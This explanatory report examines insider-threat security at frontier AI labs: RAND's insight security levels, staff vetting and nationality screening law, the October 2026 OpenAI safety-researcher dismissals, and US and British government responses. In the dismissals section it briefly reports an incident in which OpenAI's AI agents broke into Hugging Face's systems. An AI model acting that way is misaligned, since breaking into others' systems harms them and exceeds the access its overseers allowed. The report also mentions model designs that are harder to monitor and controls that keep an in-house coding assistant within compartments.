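Some controls protect a coerced employee as well as the lab. Banks put up signs saying that staff can't open the safe, because a robber has little reason to threaten a cashier who can't comply. Two-person approval can protect an engineer in the same way, because the engineer can truthfully say that no one can copy the weights alone. Just-in-time access, confidential computing, compartments and egress limits also give the engineer less to hand over. The lab should describe these controls publicly in general terms, because they can't deter someone who doesn't know about them.

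These controls don't protect what the employee remembers. They also don't always end the pressure on the employee, because whoever is making the threat may tell them to recruit a colleague or ask for more access. Behaviour monitoring might detect the theft, but it can't distinguish an employee who steals out of greed from one who steals because their brother is in a foreign jail.

A threatened employee needs someone to tell. This contact should be outside the employee's management chain and able to arrange a lawyer and approach the police. The lab also has to say in advance what will happen to the employee's job. It will probably have to reduce their access for a while, but promising continued pay and a return to comparable work would remove some of the fear that keeps people silent.

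Removing a threatened employee's access is sensible, but it can put their relatives in danger. If the access disappears the day after the threat, whoever made the threat will guess that the employee reported it, so the lab may need to present the change as a routine transfer. The measures RAND adds for protecting insights include protection for whistleblowers and, at a higher security level, a duty to report personal relationships, but none specifically offers help to an employee under threat.

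### RAND's five insight security levels

RAND's insight security levels group such controls into packages. Each level includes the controls from the levels below it and assumes that the lab already meets the matching level for model weights. The table therefore lists only controls that RAND adds for research ideas, and only a selection of those.

| Level | Measures added |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private copies of AI models for internal testing; software that detects intruders on important devices and networks; document macros off by default |
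| ISL2 | Access according to role; sharing within the teams that need the information; encrypted disks and messages; security training; procedures for departing staff; protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Formal sensitivity labels and named compartments; just-in-time access; screening of new hires; behaviour monitoring; limits on copying text and capturing screens; no personal devices or removable storage for AI research |
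| ISL4 | Two people needed to open the most sensitive insights; separate encryption for each compartment; isolated networks; shielded and soundproof rooms; no externally hosted AI coding assistants; reporting of relationships; review of publications; searches on leaving; strict travel rules |
| ISL5 | Government-style clearance for some insights; nobody in more than one top compartment; no remote work on insights; separate suppliers for different compartments; on-site living quarters; travel restrictions |

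A lab can choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that protects its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2, because it thinks spies are more likely to want the weights.

ISL1 and ISL2 would probably impose little burden, and many AI developers may already meet them. ISL3 is the first level designed to stop insiders, and staff would notice its limits on their work. Defence contractors and other security-conscious firms already follow similar rules, so a lab could probably adopt them without becoming a different kind of organisation.

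### What ISL4 and ISL5 would do to daily research

At ISL4, a researcher would leave her phone outside and pass a biometric check to enter the building. Her computer would not be connected to the internet, and the rooms where she works would have no wireless network. She would need a second authorised person with her to open the most sensitive results. She might not be allowed to know that another team's work existed, even if she had an idea that depended on it.

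Someone working in a secure environment could use an AI coding assistant only if it ran inside that environment. A frontier lab can meet this restriction more easily than most companies because it can run its own model there. The lab would still have to stop the assistant from carrying information between compartments.

Some rules for employees with access would also apply outside the workplace. Employees would report certain relationships to the lab, ask for review before publishing an article, and work remotely only from fixed locations that the lab had approved. They could also have their bags searched when leaving a secure area.

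At ISL5, a researcher could not work on protected ideas from home. She would belong to only one top compartment, even if the most useful experiment combined methods from two. RAND says that such a lab might provide living quarters on site. The lab would make no exceptions to the rules during an emergency. If a training run failed at night and the only person who could fix it was elsewhere, the run would have to wait.

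The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether this would be worthwhile. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be a heavy burden, but they differed over whether a particular organisation's secrets justified so much disruption. That depends largely on how long the secrets stay valuable, since a lab would gain little by slowing its researchers for a year to protect a technique that rivals will discover in a month.

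A lab that waits until it needs ISL4 or ISL5 will be late, because shielded buildings, vetted staff and verified suppliers can take years to arrange. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argued that models were improving over months while safeguards able to withstand a determined state took years to build. He concluded that labs should operate as strategic national assets, which assumes that the models will become as important as their developers predict. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue more cautiously for starting the slow parts early, so that a lab keeps the option without committing to every measure.

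Some of this preparation has begun for model weights. The SL5 Task Force, formed in 2025, has been developing recommendations for labs that want to reach the top level of RAND's original scale. The recommendations can keep a lab from starting construction on the wrong design, but they don't shorten the time it takes to build a facility.

### Where the labs stand

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. It also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", Mehta reports. Rosen now directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according to 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, had rated frontier labs slightly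 higher, as broadly equivalent to SL3. Both assessments concern model weights, and there is no comparable public estimate for any lab on the insight scale.

Anthropic has said more than most companies about which insiders its safeguards cover. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, as amended in May 2025, excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. The policy defined them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore covered theft by an accountant without such access, but not by an engineer who worked on the servers that held the weights. This is a large exclusion, because a foreign intelligence service would rather recruit the engineer.

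It is unclear how many people the exclusion covered. Anthropic runs its models partly in other companies' data centres, where many technicians can get near the machines. Few of them have access to a system that processes weights if the term is read narrowly, but hundreds might if it is read broadly, including people whom no one at Anthropic has met.

The company's later statements are consistent with that position. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, mentions controls against the theft of weights as part of its ASL-3 protections. According to Mehta's summary of the August edition, the company acknowledged that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required. The admission is credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest,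 but the claim about other developers is harder to accept because Anthropic can't inspect their systems.

Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors insider risk. Constantin reports that the company has also recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, in which staff monitor other employees. In a filing with US regulators before its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors about "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and about states or competitors putting pressure on existing staff. Companies list many risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic also wrote that people using false identities had already targeted it.

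OpenAI has hired from the CIA, according to the same report. Its head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. In reply to the report about SL3, OpenAI said its protection had many layers and used AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*.

Former intelligence officers know how recruiters choose and approach their targets, so a lab has good reason to hire them. But nobody can tell from their careers, or from turnstiles, how many thefts a lab would stop. Rosen said the labs lack isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and narrower access for employees, all of which are less visible to a visitor. She warned that these measures would slow model improvement and carry a real economic cost.

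### Secrecy and safety concerns

Controls on information can also make it harder for people to warn about danger. A safety researcher in an open lab may hear over lunch that another team plans a change that would make a model harder to supervise, but in a compartmentalised lab she may not find out until the model is finished. If she does find out, her evidence is probably in a document she isn't allowed to show anyone outside the project.

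RAND includes whistleblower protection at ISL2 and adds reviews of staff publications two levels later. This order is sensible because employees need a safe way to raise concerns before the lab closes the informal ones. A lab can also put safety staff inside each compartment and let them report to the board. Outside assessors can do similar work, but each becomes another insider with access to secrets.

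Rules about sensitive information give managers a lawful reason to dismiss someone, and outsiders can rarely check whether it was the real reason. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. It was not clear what information. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. He also said he had previously warned the board that the company's defences against foreign spies were inadequate. OpenAI denied that his warnings led to his dismissal.

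### The October 2026 dismissals

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. The company said they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Press reports linked the dismissals to claims that the researchers had shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of them of spying or of working for a competitor.

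On 8 October the three published a letter to the company's oversight bodies, saying they had acted within the working norms of the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They denied being the source for an article in The Information about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor. They also said OpenAI's public handling of the matter had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

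Korbak said he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job and that nobody gave him further details (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. The letter said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

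Wang said the company's explanation concerned an executive's email account. According to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which cites TechCrunch, she said she was given access for recruitment work and asked the IT department to remove that access when she finished. She said she later opened a confidential email by accident in a phone app and told the executive soon afterwards.

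OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, which it encouraged, and that it was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. The company also agreed with the researchers that the whole industry should commit to keeping frontier models open to monitoring. It promised to proceed with plans to embed outside safety assessors, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

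The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the researchers had broken, and said it generally keeps employment matters private. That practice often protects employees, but these researchers had already spoken publicly, and they can't rebut an accusation that the company won't describe. The researchers have an obvious interest in presenting their conduct as harmless. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about confidential documents while trying to make a model safer.

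If Wang's account is accurate, OpenAI also failed to apply least privilege, because she kept access to the executive's email after she no longer needed it. An expiry date on the permission would have ended her access without anyone having to remember to revoke it, which would have protected both her and the executive.

The effect on other employees is the same whichever account is true. An OpenAI employee with a concern about a model knows that three colleagues who dealt with outside safety groups lost their jobs, but may not know which of their actions was forbidden. Wang warned staff that they could be next "without being told why". OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing what employees may tell an outside assessor and who can approve further disclosures. An independent reviewer could also examine the evidence in disputed dismissals without making the secrets public.

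## Vetting, nationality and the role of government

Unlike least privilege and two-person approval, which apply to every employee alike, vetting assesses each person individually, so a lab with many foreign researchers soon has to decide whether citizenship should count. US law gives private employers less freedom to consider citizenship than many of them think.

### What a lab may ask

The US Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to hire, fire or recruit people on the basis of citizenship, immigration status or national origin. Export controls do not override this prohibition, according to the US Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), although some companies have assumed that they do. Export controls restrict who may see certain technology, but they contain no hiring requirements.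 An employer may limit a job by citizenship only if a law, regulation, government contract or executive order requires it.

The protection depends partly on a person's immigration status. Export rules treat citizens, green-card holders (permanent residents), refugees and people with asylum as "US persons", and most of the non-citizens in this group also have the Act's protection against citizenship discrimination. People on temporary work visas, which many AI researchers hold, lack that protection, but civil rights law still bars employers from treating them worse because of the country they come from. A lab may decline to sponsor visas for a role, but it would run a serious legal risk if it sponsored Indian engineers and refused Chinese ones.

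| What the lab wants to know | Safer way to ask | Likely to cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person may work in the US | The standard work-permission form (Form I-9), with documents the employee chooses from the official list | Insisting on a passport or green card |
| Whether an export licence is needed | Asking only people whose jobs involve controlled technology, explaining why, and filing the answer separately | Adding the question to Form I-9 |
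| Whether someone abroad could put pressure on the person | Asking everyone in a sensitive role the same questions about travel, contacts and money | Asking only staff born in one country |

General Motors required green-card holders to show a foreign passport as a condition of employment. It had to stop under a settlement with the Justice Department, according to the National Law Review.

California law also makes vetting harder. If an employer pays an outside firm to investigate a candidate, the candidate must agree in writing, be told the nature and scope of the inquiry, and be able to request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the person it describes. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*,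 which reports his testimony, suggests that Congress could override the state procedures for a few sensitive AI roles.

But a candidate who can read the report can also correct it. Two prominent AI researchers have names that are written in English as Yao Shunyu. One left OpenAI for Tencent, and the other left Anthropic for Google DeepMind. An investigator who confused them could ruin the second man's career, and if the procedure were secret, he might never find out why.

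### What a government clearance adds

An ordinary background check covers a person's identity, education, past jobs and perhaps criminal record. For a US security clearance, government investigators can also search intelligence files and interview former colleagues and neighbours. The applicant fills in a questionnaire about foreign contacts, debts and travel, and lying on it is a crime. Officials weigh the results against the 13 published guidelines in SEAD-4, which cover concerns such as foreign influence and financial problems. Automated checks continue after the person starts work.

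A lab that wants security clearances for its staff needs a government agency to sponsor each one. Agencies normally do this because the person needs access to classified information, not to protect a lab's own secrets. Clearances are also almost always limited to US citizens, so a lab that required them for all its research would lose much of its staff. A clearance doesn't guarantee loyalty either, as Ana Montes held one while she spied for Cuba.

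Just Security proposes that labs use the government's SEAD-4 security clearance guidelines to vet people for their most sensitive roles, without requiring a clearance. A lab could ask the same questions as the government but would lack access to its intelligence files. It might learn, for example, that an engineer's brother works for a Chinese ministry but have no way to find out what he does there. A cautious manager would probably refuse access, and the engineer would have little chance to prove the manager wrong.

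### The deemed-export rule

A lab may hire a foreign researcher and still need permission to show them certain information. Under the deemed-export rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. For example, a lab that wants a Chinese citizen on a work visa to help design a custom AI chip may need permission from BIS before sharing controlled technology with them.

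1. The lab checks whether the design information is on the Commerce Control List. In these rules, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Published work is exempt, and so is research intended for open publication.
2. It checks the engineer's status. The rule does not apply to US citizens, green-card holders, refugees or people with asylum.
3. It identifies the country that counts, which is that of the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain would be treated as British.
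4. It asks whether sending the same information to that country would need a licence. Exceptions cover some partner countries, but China has no comparable one.
5. If the answer is yes, the lab applies to BIS, with a separate application for each person. It sends the engineer's passport, visa and work permit, a letter describing the job, a plan for controlling the technology, and a CV that explains any gaps and lists military service.
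6. BIS approves the application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach the wrong users and the lab accepts its conditions. The engineer has to promise in writing not to pass the technology on, and the lab has to report every year on the engineer's visa and employment. Until approval comes, the lab must keep the engineer away from the controlled work.

The documents and conditions come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). The guidelines count conversation and "visual inspection" as forms of release, so an engineer who reads the controlled details on a colleague's whiteboard may have received an export without a file transfer.

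The rule is a poor test of who might spy. It treats a researcher born in Shanghai who becomes a Canadian citizen as Canadian, even if her parents still live in Shanghai. It stops applying to a person once they get a green card. Mint's *AI national security threat* notes that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, had one.

It also does not cover much of what labs most want to protect. A new way to clean training data may be very valuable without matching any entry on the control list. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. However, Just Security argues that a model's answers can sometimes count as controlled technology. For example, a researcher testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon might receive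 controlled information that nobody at the lab had seen before.

### Technology control plans

Companies with controlled information use a technology control plan to keep it from people who lack permission to see it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* list six things that officials look for in one. For a lab that runs weapons tests on unreleased models, they might work like this:

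- **Management commitment.** A named executive is responsible for the plan and can stop a test.
- **Physical security.** The tests take place in a room that only the test team's badges open.
- **Information security.** The results go to separate storage, and the system records every prompt and answer.
- **Personnel screening.** The lab checks each tester's export status, and looks more closely at those with the most access.
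- **Training.** Testers learn which answers they can't discuss with colleagues outside the team.
- **Self-evaluation.** Someone outside the team regularly compares the access list with the people who actually used the system.

The main change that AI requires is recording the model's answers as well as who used it. An aerospace firm's sensitive drawings already exist, so a log of who opened them is enough. A model can produce new controlled information at any time, so a log of its users alone would not show what they received.

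Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used such plans for decades, which is good evidence that a company can operate under one but doesn't show how many thefts they prevented. The plans depend on people following the rules, so they work better against a careless engineer than a dishonest one.

### The argument for screening by nationality

The argument for screening by nationality is that states have leverage over their own citizens. It does not assume that researchers are disloyal. Like two-person approval, screening might also protect researchers, because they would have less to hand over if a state pressured them.

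On 29 April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent nearly identical letters to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Office of Senator Jim Banks published the text in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). The senators cited a 2025 report that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as national policy, and that relatives or money in mainland China make someone particularly vulnerable to pressure. They asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed, how many could access model weights, and which roles, if any, were closed to them. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* reported that lawmakers were now examining insider access as well as hacking.

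The leverage is real, but citizenship is a poor measure of it. The senators' count would include a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California and leave out a naturalised American whose mother lives in Beijing. If the reported policy targets people by ethnicity, the lab also learns little from a person's citizenship about whom the ministry will approach.

The question about closed roles also puts companies in an awkward position. "Chinese nationals" include green-card holders, and the law protects most of them from discrimination based on citizenship. A lab that told the senators it barred all Chinese nationals from a role, without a legal requirement to do so, might be admitting to a violation.

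Others want scrutiny of all foreign staff. In November 2026 Amy Kremer, chair of the campaign group Humans First, called inadequate oversight of AI companies a national security threat, according to Mint. She also argued that a spy need not steal a whole model, a point that applies to American employees as well.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department has already tried organising prosecutions around one country. It launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. Many of the resulting cases accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or jobs from universities and grant agencies, without alleging theft.

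Several of these cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee engineer, in 2021 after a jury could not agree on a verdict. Prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, in January 2022. A jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts that April, but the trial judge threw out three of them and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024.

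Reporters at *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 cases from the programme in December 2021. They found that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, that about a quarter had been convicted, and that only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. The conviction share was low partly because some defendants were in China and never stood trial. The programme also had clear successes, and the department counted the case of Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer who courted a GE engineer, among them.

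In February 2022 Matthew Olsen, who headed the department's National Security Division, ended the initiative. He said he had found no evidence that prosecutors acted out of bias, but that grouping cases under a country's name had helped create a harmful perception that they did. Although the initiative was aimed at China's government, it prosecuted people who were not Chinese nationals, including Hu, a Canadian citizen, and Chen, an American citizen.

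### Whether suspicion drives researchers away

Opponents of excluding Chinese researchers often cite MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which puts the Chinese share of top AI researchers in US institutions at 38 per cent in 2022. The figure is based on researchers whose papers were accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75 per cent of the total, up from 58 per cent in 2019.

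Most top Chinese AI researchers already in the United States have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. This shows no sign of an exodus, since about 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a PhD have historically stayed long term.

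The ten who left were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at some of China's best universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, whose company, Moonshot AI, makes the Kimi models that some American start-ups now build on. A lab could therefore lose a lot even if few people leave.

The United States may have more trouble attracting the next group. In 2019, 56 per cent of the Chinese-origin researchers in the sample worked or studied at US institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang note that the 2022 study gives no equivalent figure, but one can be estimated. US institutions had 42 per cent of the authors that year, and 38 per cent of those were of Chinese origin, so Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions made up about 16 per cent of the sample. Chinese-origin researchers overall made up 47 per cent, so roughly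 a third of them were at US institutions.

The same calculation for 2019 also gives about 16 per cent of the whole sample. Top researchers from China who work in America therefore make up about the same share of the field as before, despite what looks like a steep fall. The number who stayed in China grew, and China's improving companies and universities could explain much of that growth even without American suspicion. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70 per cent of researchers with Chinese first degrees had remained in China in 2025.

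Other counts suggest that more established academics are leaving. A *Newsweek* report carried by the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm cites Princeton researchers who counted about 50 academics of Chinese origin moving from US universities to China in the first half of 2025, and more than 850 since 2011. Those figures cover every field, so they are weak evidence about AI labs. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way.

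The evidence that suspicion makes people unhappy is stronger than the evidence that it makes them leave the country. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Sheehan and Zhuang also describe visa delays, pandemic travel restrictions and the attraction of Chinese companies during the same period, so nobody can say how many departures each factor caused. China's curbs on its own researchers' travel may also discourage some people from returning to China.

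The Yao Shunyu who left Anthropic in 2025 wrote that the company's public statements about China accounted for about 40 per cent of his decision. He moved to another American company, Google DeepMind. A lab that screens by nationality while its competitors don't will probably lose more researchers to them.

### Controlling access by role

Just Security argues that labs should base access on the job and the technology, and check people more closely the more damage they could do. For most employees, labs would only check immigration status and compare names with government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models or test models for weapons and cyber capabilities would also answer questions about regular travel, continuing contacts and financial ties abroad. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest checks.

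A rough calculation shows why this might work better than excluding people. Suppose 1,000 people at a lab have access to something important, 250 of them are Chinese citizens, and pressure from their government makes each of the 250 four times as likely to steal as a colleague (1 in 500 instead of 1 in 2,000). These risks are invented, and were chosen to favor the case for exclusion.

| Policy | People with access | Expected number of thieves among them |
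|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 0.88 |
| Exclude all Chinese citizens | 750 | 0.38 |
| Limit access to 200 people by role, with the same mix of nationalities | 200 | 0.18 |
| Limit access to 200 people and exclude Chinese citizens | 200 | 0.10 |

Limiting access by role reduces the risk by about 80 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for excluding Chinese citizens. Adding the exclusion to the role limit reduces the risk slightly further, but the lab would have to replace 50 people in its most important jobs, at least 49 of whom are almost certainly loyal. A foreign service would also respond by recruiting among the other 200, which would reduce the benefit.

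The calculation is less reassuring for research ideas, because a lab may need more than 200 people to know them in order to do its work. The proposal would also still involve some exclusion. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a separate set of rules, cover military technology, and US policy is to deny licences under them for Chinese nationals. Just Security accepts that labs would probably have to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons tests.

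Questions about foreign contacts also affect people with families abroad the most. A Chinese engineer who calls her parents every Sunday has "continuing contact" with Chinese nationals, while an American who has secretly offered to sell a training method may have no such contact. If managers treat every foreign contact as a reason to refuse access, the lab will in effect be screening by nationality. To prevent that, it would have to record why it refused each person and let someone outside the team review the decision.

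On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities, so it shut both models down worldwide within hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. It also had to stop its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the order 18 days later, on 30 June. Because the order applied by nationality rather than by role, it affected even people with no access to the weights. A lab with working access tiers could at least have kept the models available to its American staff and customers.

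### What the US government offers

A week before that order, on 5 June, President Trump had signed a memorandum that took a different approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. The government's help may include sharing threat intelligence, testing defences, protecting data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting".

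Government help could solve the problem that Lyons described. An agency could check a candidate against its own files and send the lab only a recommendation, without revealing its sources. But the candidate would have even less chance to see or correct a mistake. The memorandum permits this kind of help but does not require it. Its deadline passed on 3 October, and there has been no public account of a lab receiving vetting assistance.

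Former officials want the government to do more. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July, H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence "has lagged way behind". He blamed the focus on counterterrorism after the September 2001 attacks, which drew resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American firms. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies.

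Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) notes that a White House memorandum had directed national security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but that the White House had not created a dedicated counterintelligence framework, as it had for quantum technology. The executive orders on quantum technology give the FBI and intelligence agencies specific tasks. The witnesses no longer run any of these agencies and may not know about classified work. Still, a lab that wants help needs to know which agency to call, and the memorandum spreads responsibility among several.

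The Justice Department focuses mainly on prosecution. In February 2023, a year after he ended the China Initiative, Olsen began jointly leading the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which later worked on the Ding case. It was organised around sensitive technologies and had teams in 12 metropolitan areas. According to MeriTalk's *Justice, Commerce Security Leaders to Head New Tech Strike Force*, it was meant to build partnerships with companies as well as prosecute people. The government has since disbanded it.

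On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche had set up in October. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists six functions, including coordinating AI cases, avoiding overlap between investigations and recommending priorities. The members named in ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* all come from within the department, including the FBI and the National Security Division. The task force could make prosecutions more consistent, but none of its listed functions is to help a lab vet staff or recognise a recruiter.

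Congress may use the Pentagon's budget to demand more from the labs themselves. In September Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, a bill that would apply to large AI developers, and companies using their models, that have at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that these suppliers would have to describe their vetting and insider-threat measures, confirm the information every 90 days and report acute national security risks within 72 hours. The bill, which is still a proposal, would give officials more information about the labs' defences, but accurate reports would not guarantee that a company's vetting is strong.

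### How Britain handles it

In Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, the government gives companies security advice through the National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic intelligence service, MI5. The authority publishes guidance on screening staff, managing insider risk and recognising fake recruiters on networking sites. A start-up can use this guidance without a government contract, but it still has to make its own hiring decisions.

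British security clearances also need a government sponsor. They depend less on citizenship than American ones do, although some posts are reserved for British citizens. Applicants must usually have lived in the UK for a period, typically five years for Security Check and ten for the more intrusive Developed Vetting, because investigators need a history they can examine. A foreign researcher who has lived in London for long enough may therefore qualify.

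British discrimination law also gives employers more discretion than US law does. The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination based on nationality, but makes an exception for proportionate steps to safeguard national security. The equivalent exception in US civil rights law covers only jobs for which a statute or presidential order imposes a security requirement. A British lab would still have to show that excluding someone was proportionate, which would be difficult if restricting access to a few files would have been enough.

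Britain openly screens by nationality at its universities. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign citizens need a certificate from the Foreign Office for postgraduate study or research in sensitive subjects. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt, while Chinese, Indian and Saudi citizens are not. Officials consider each applicant individually and do not ban any nationality outright. But they give refused applicants little explanation, so outsiders can't tell how many refusals stopped a real threat and how many only sent a good researcher to another country.
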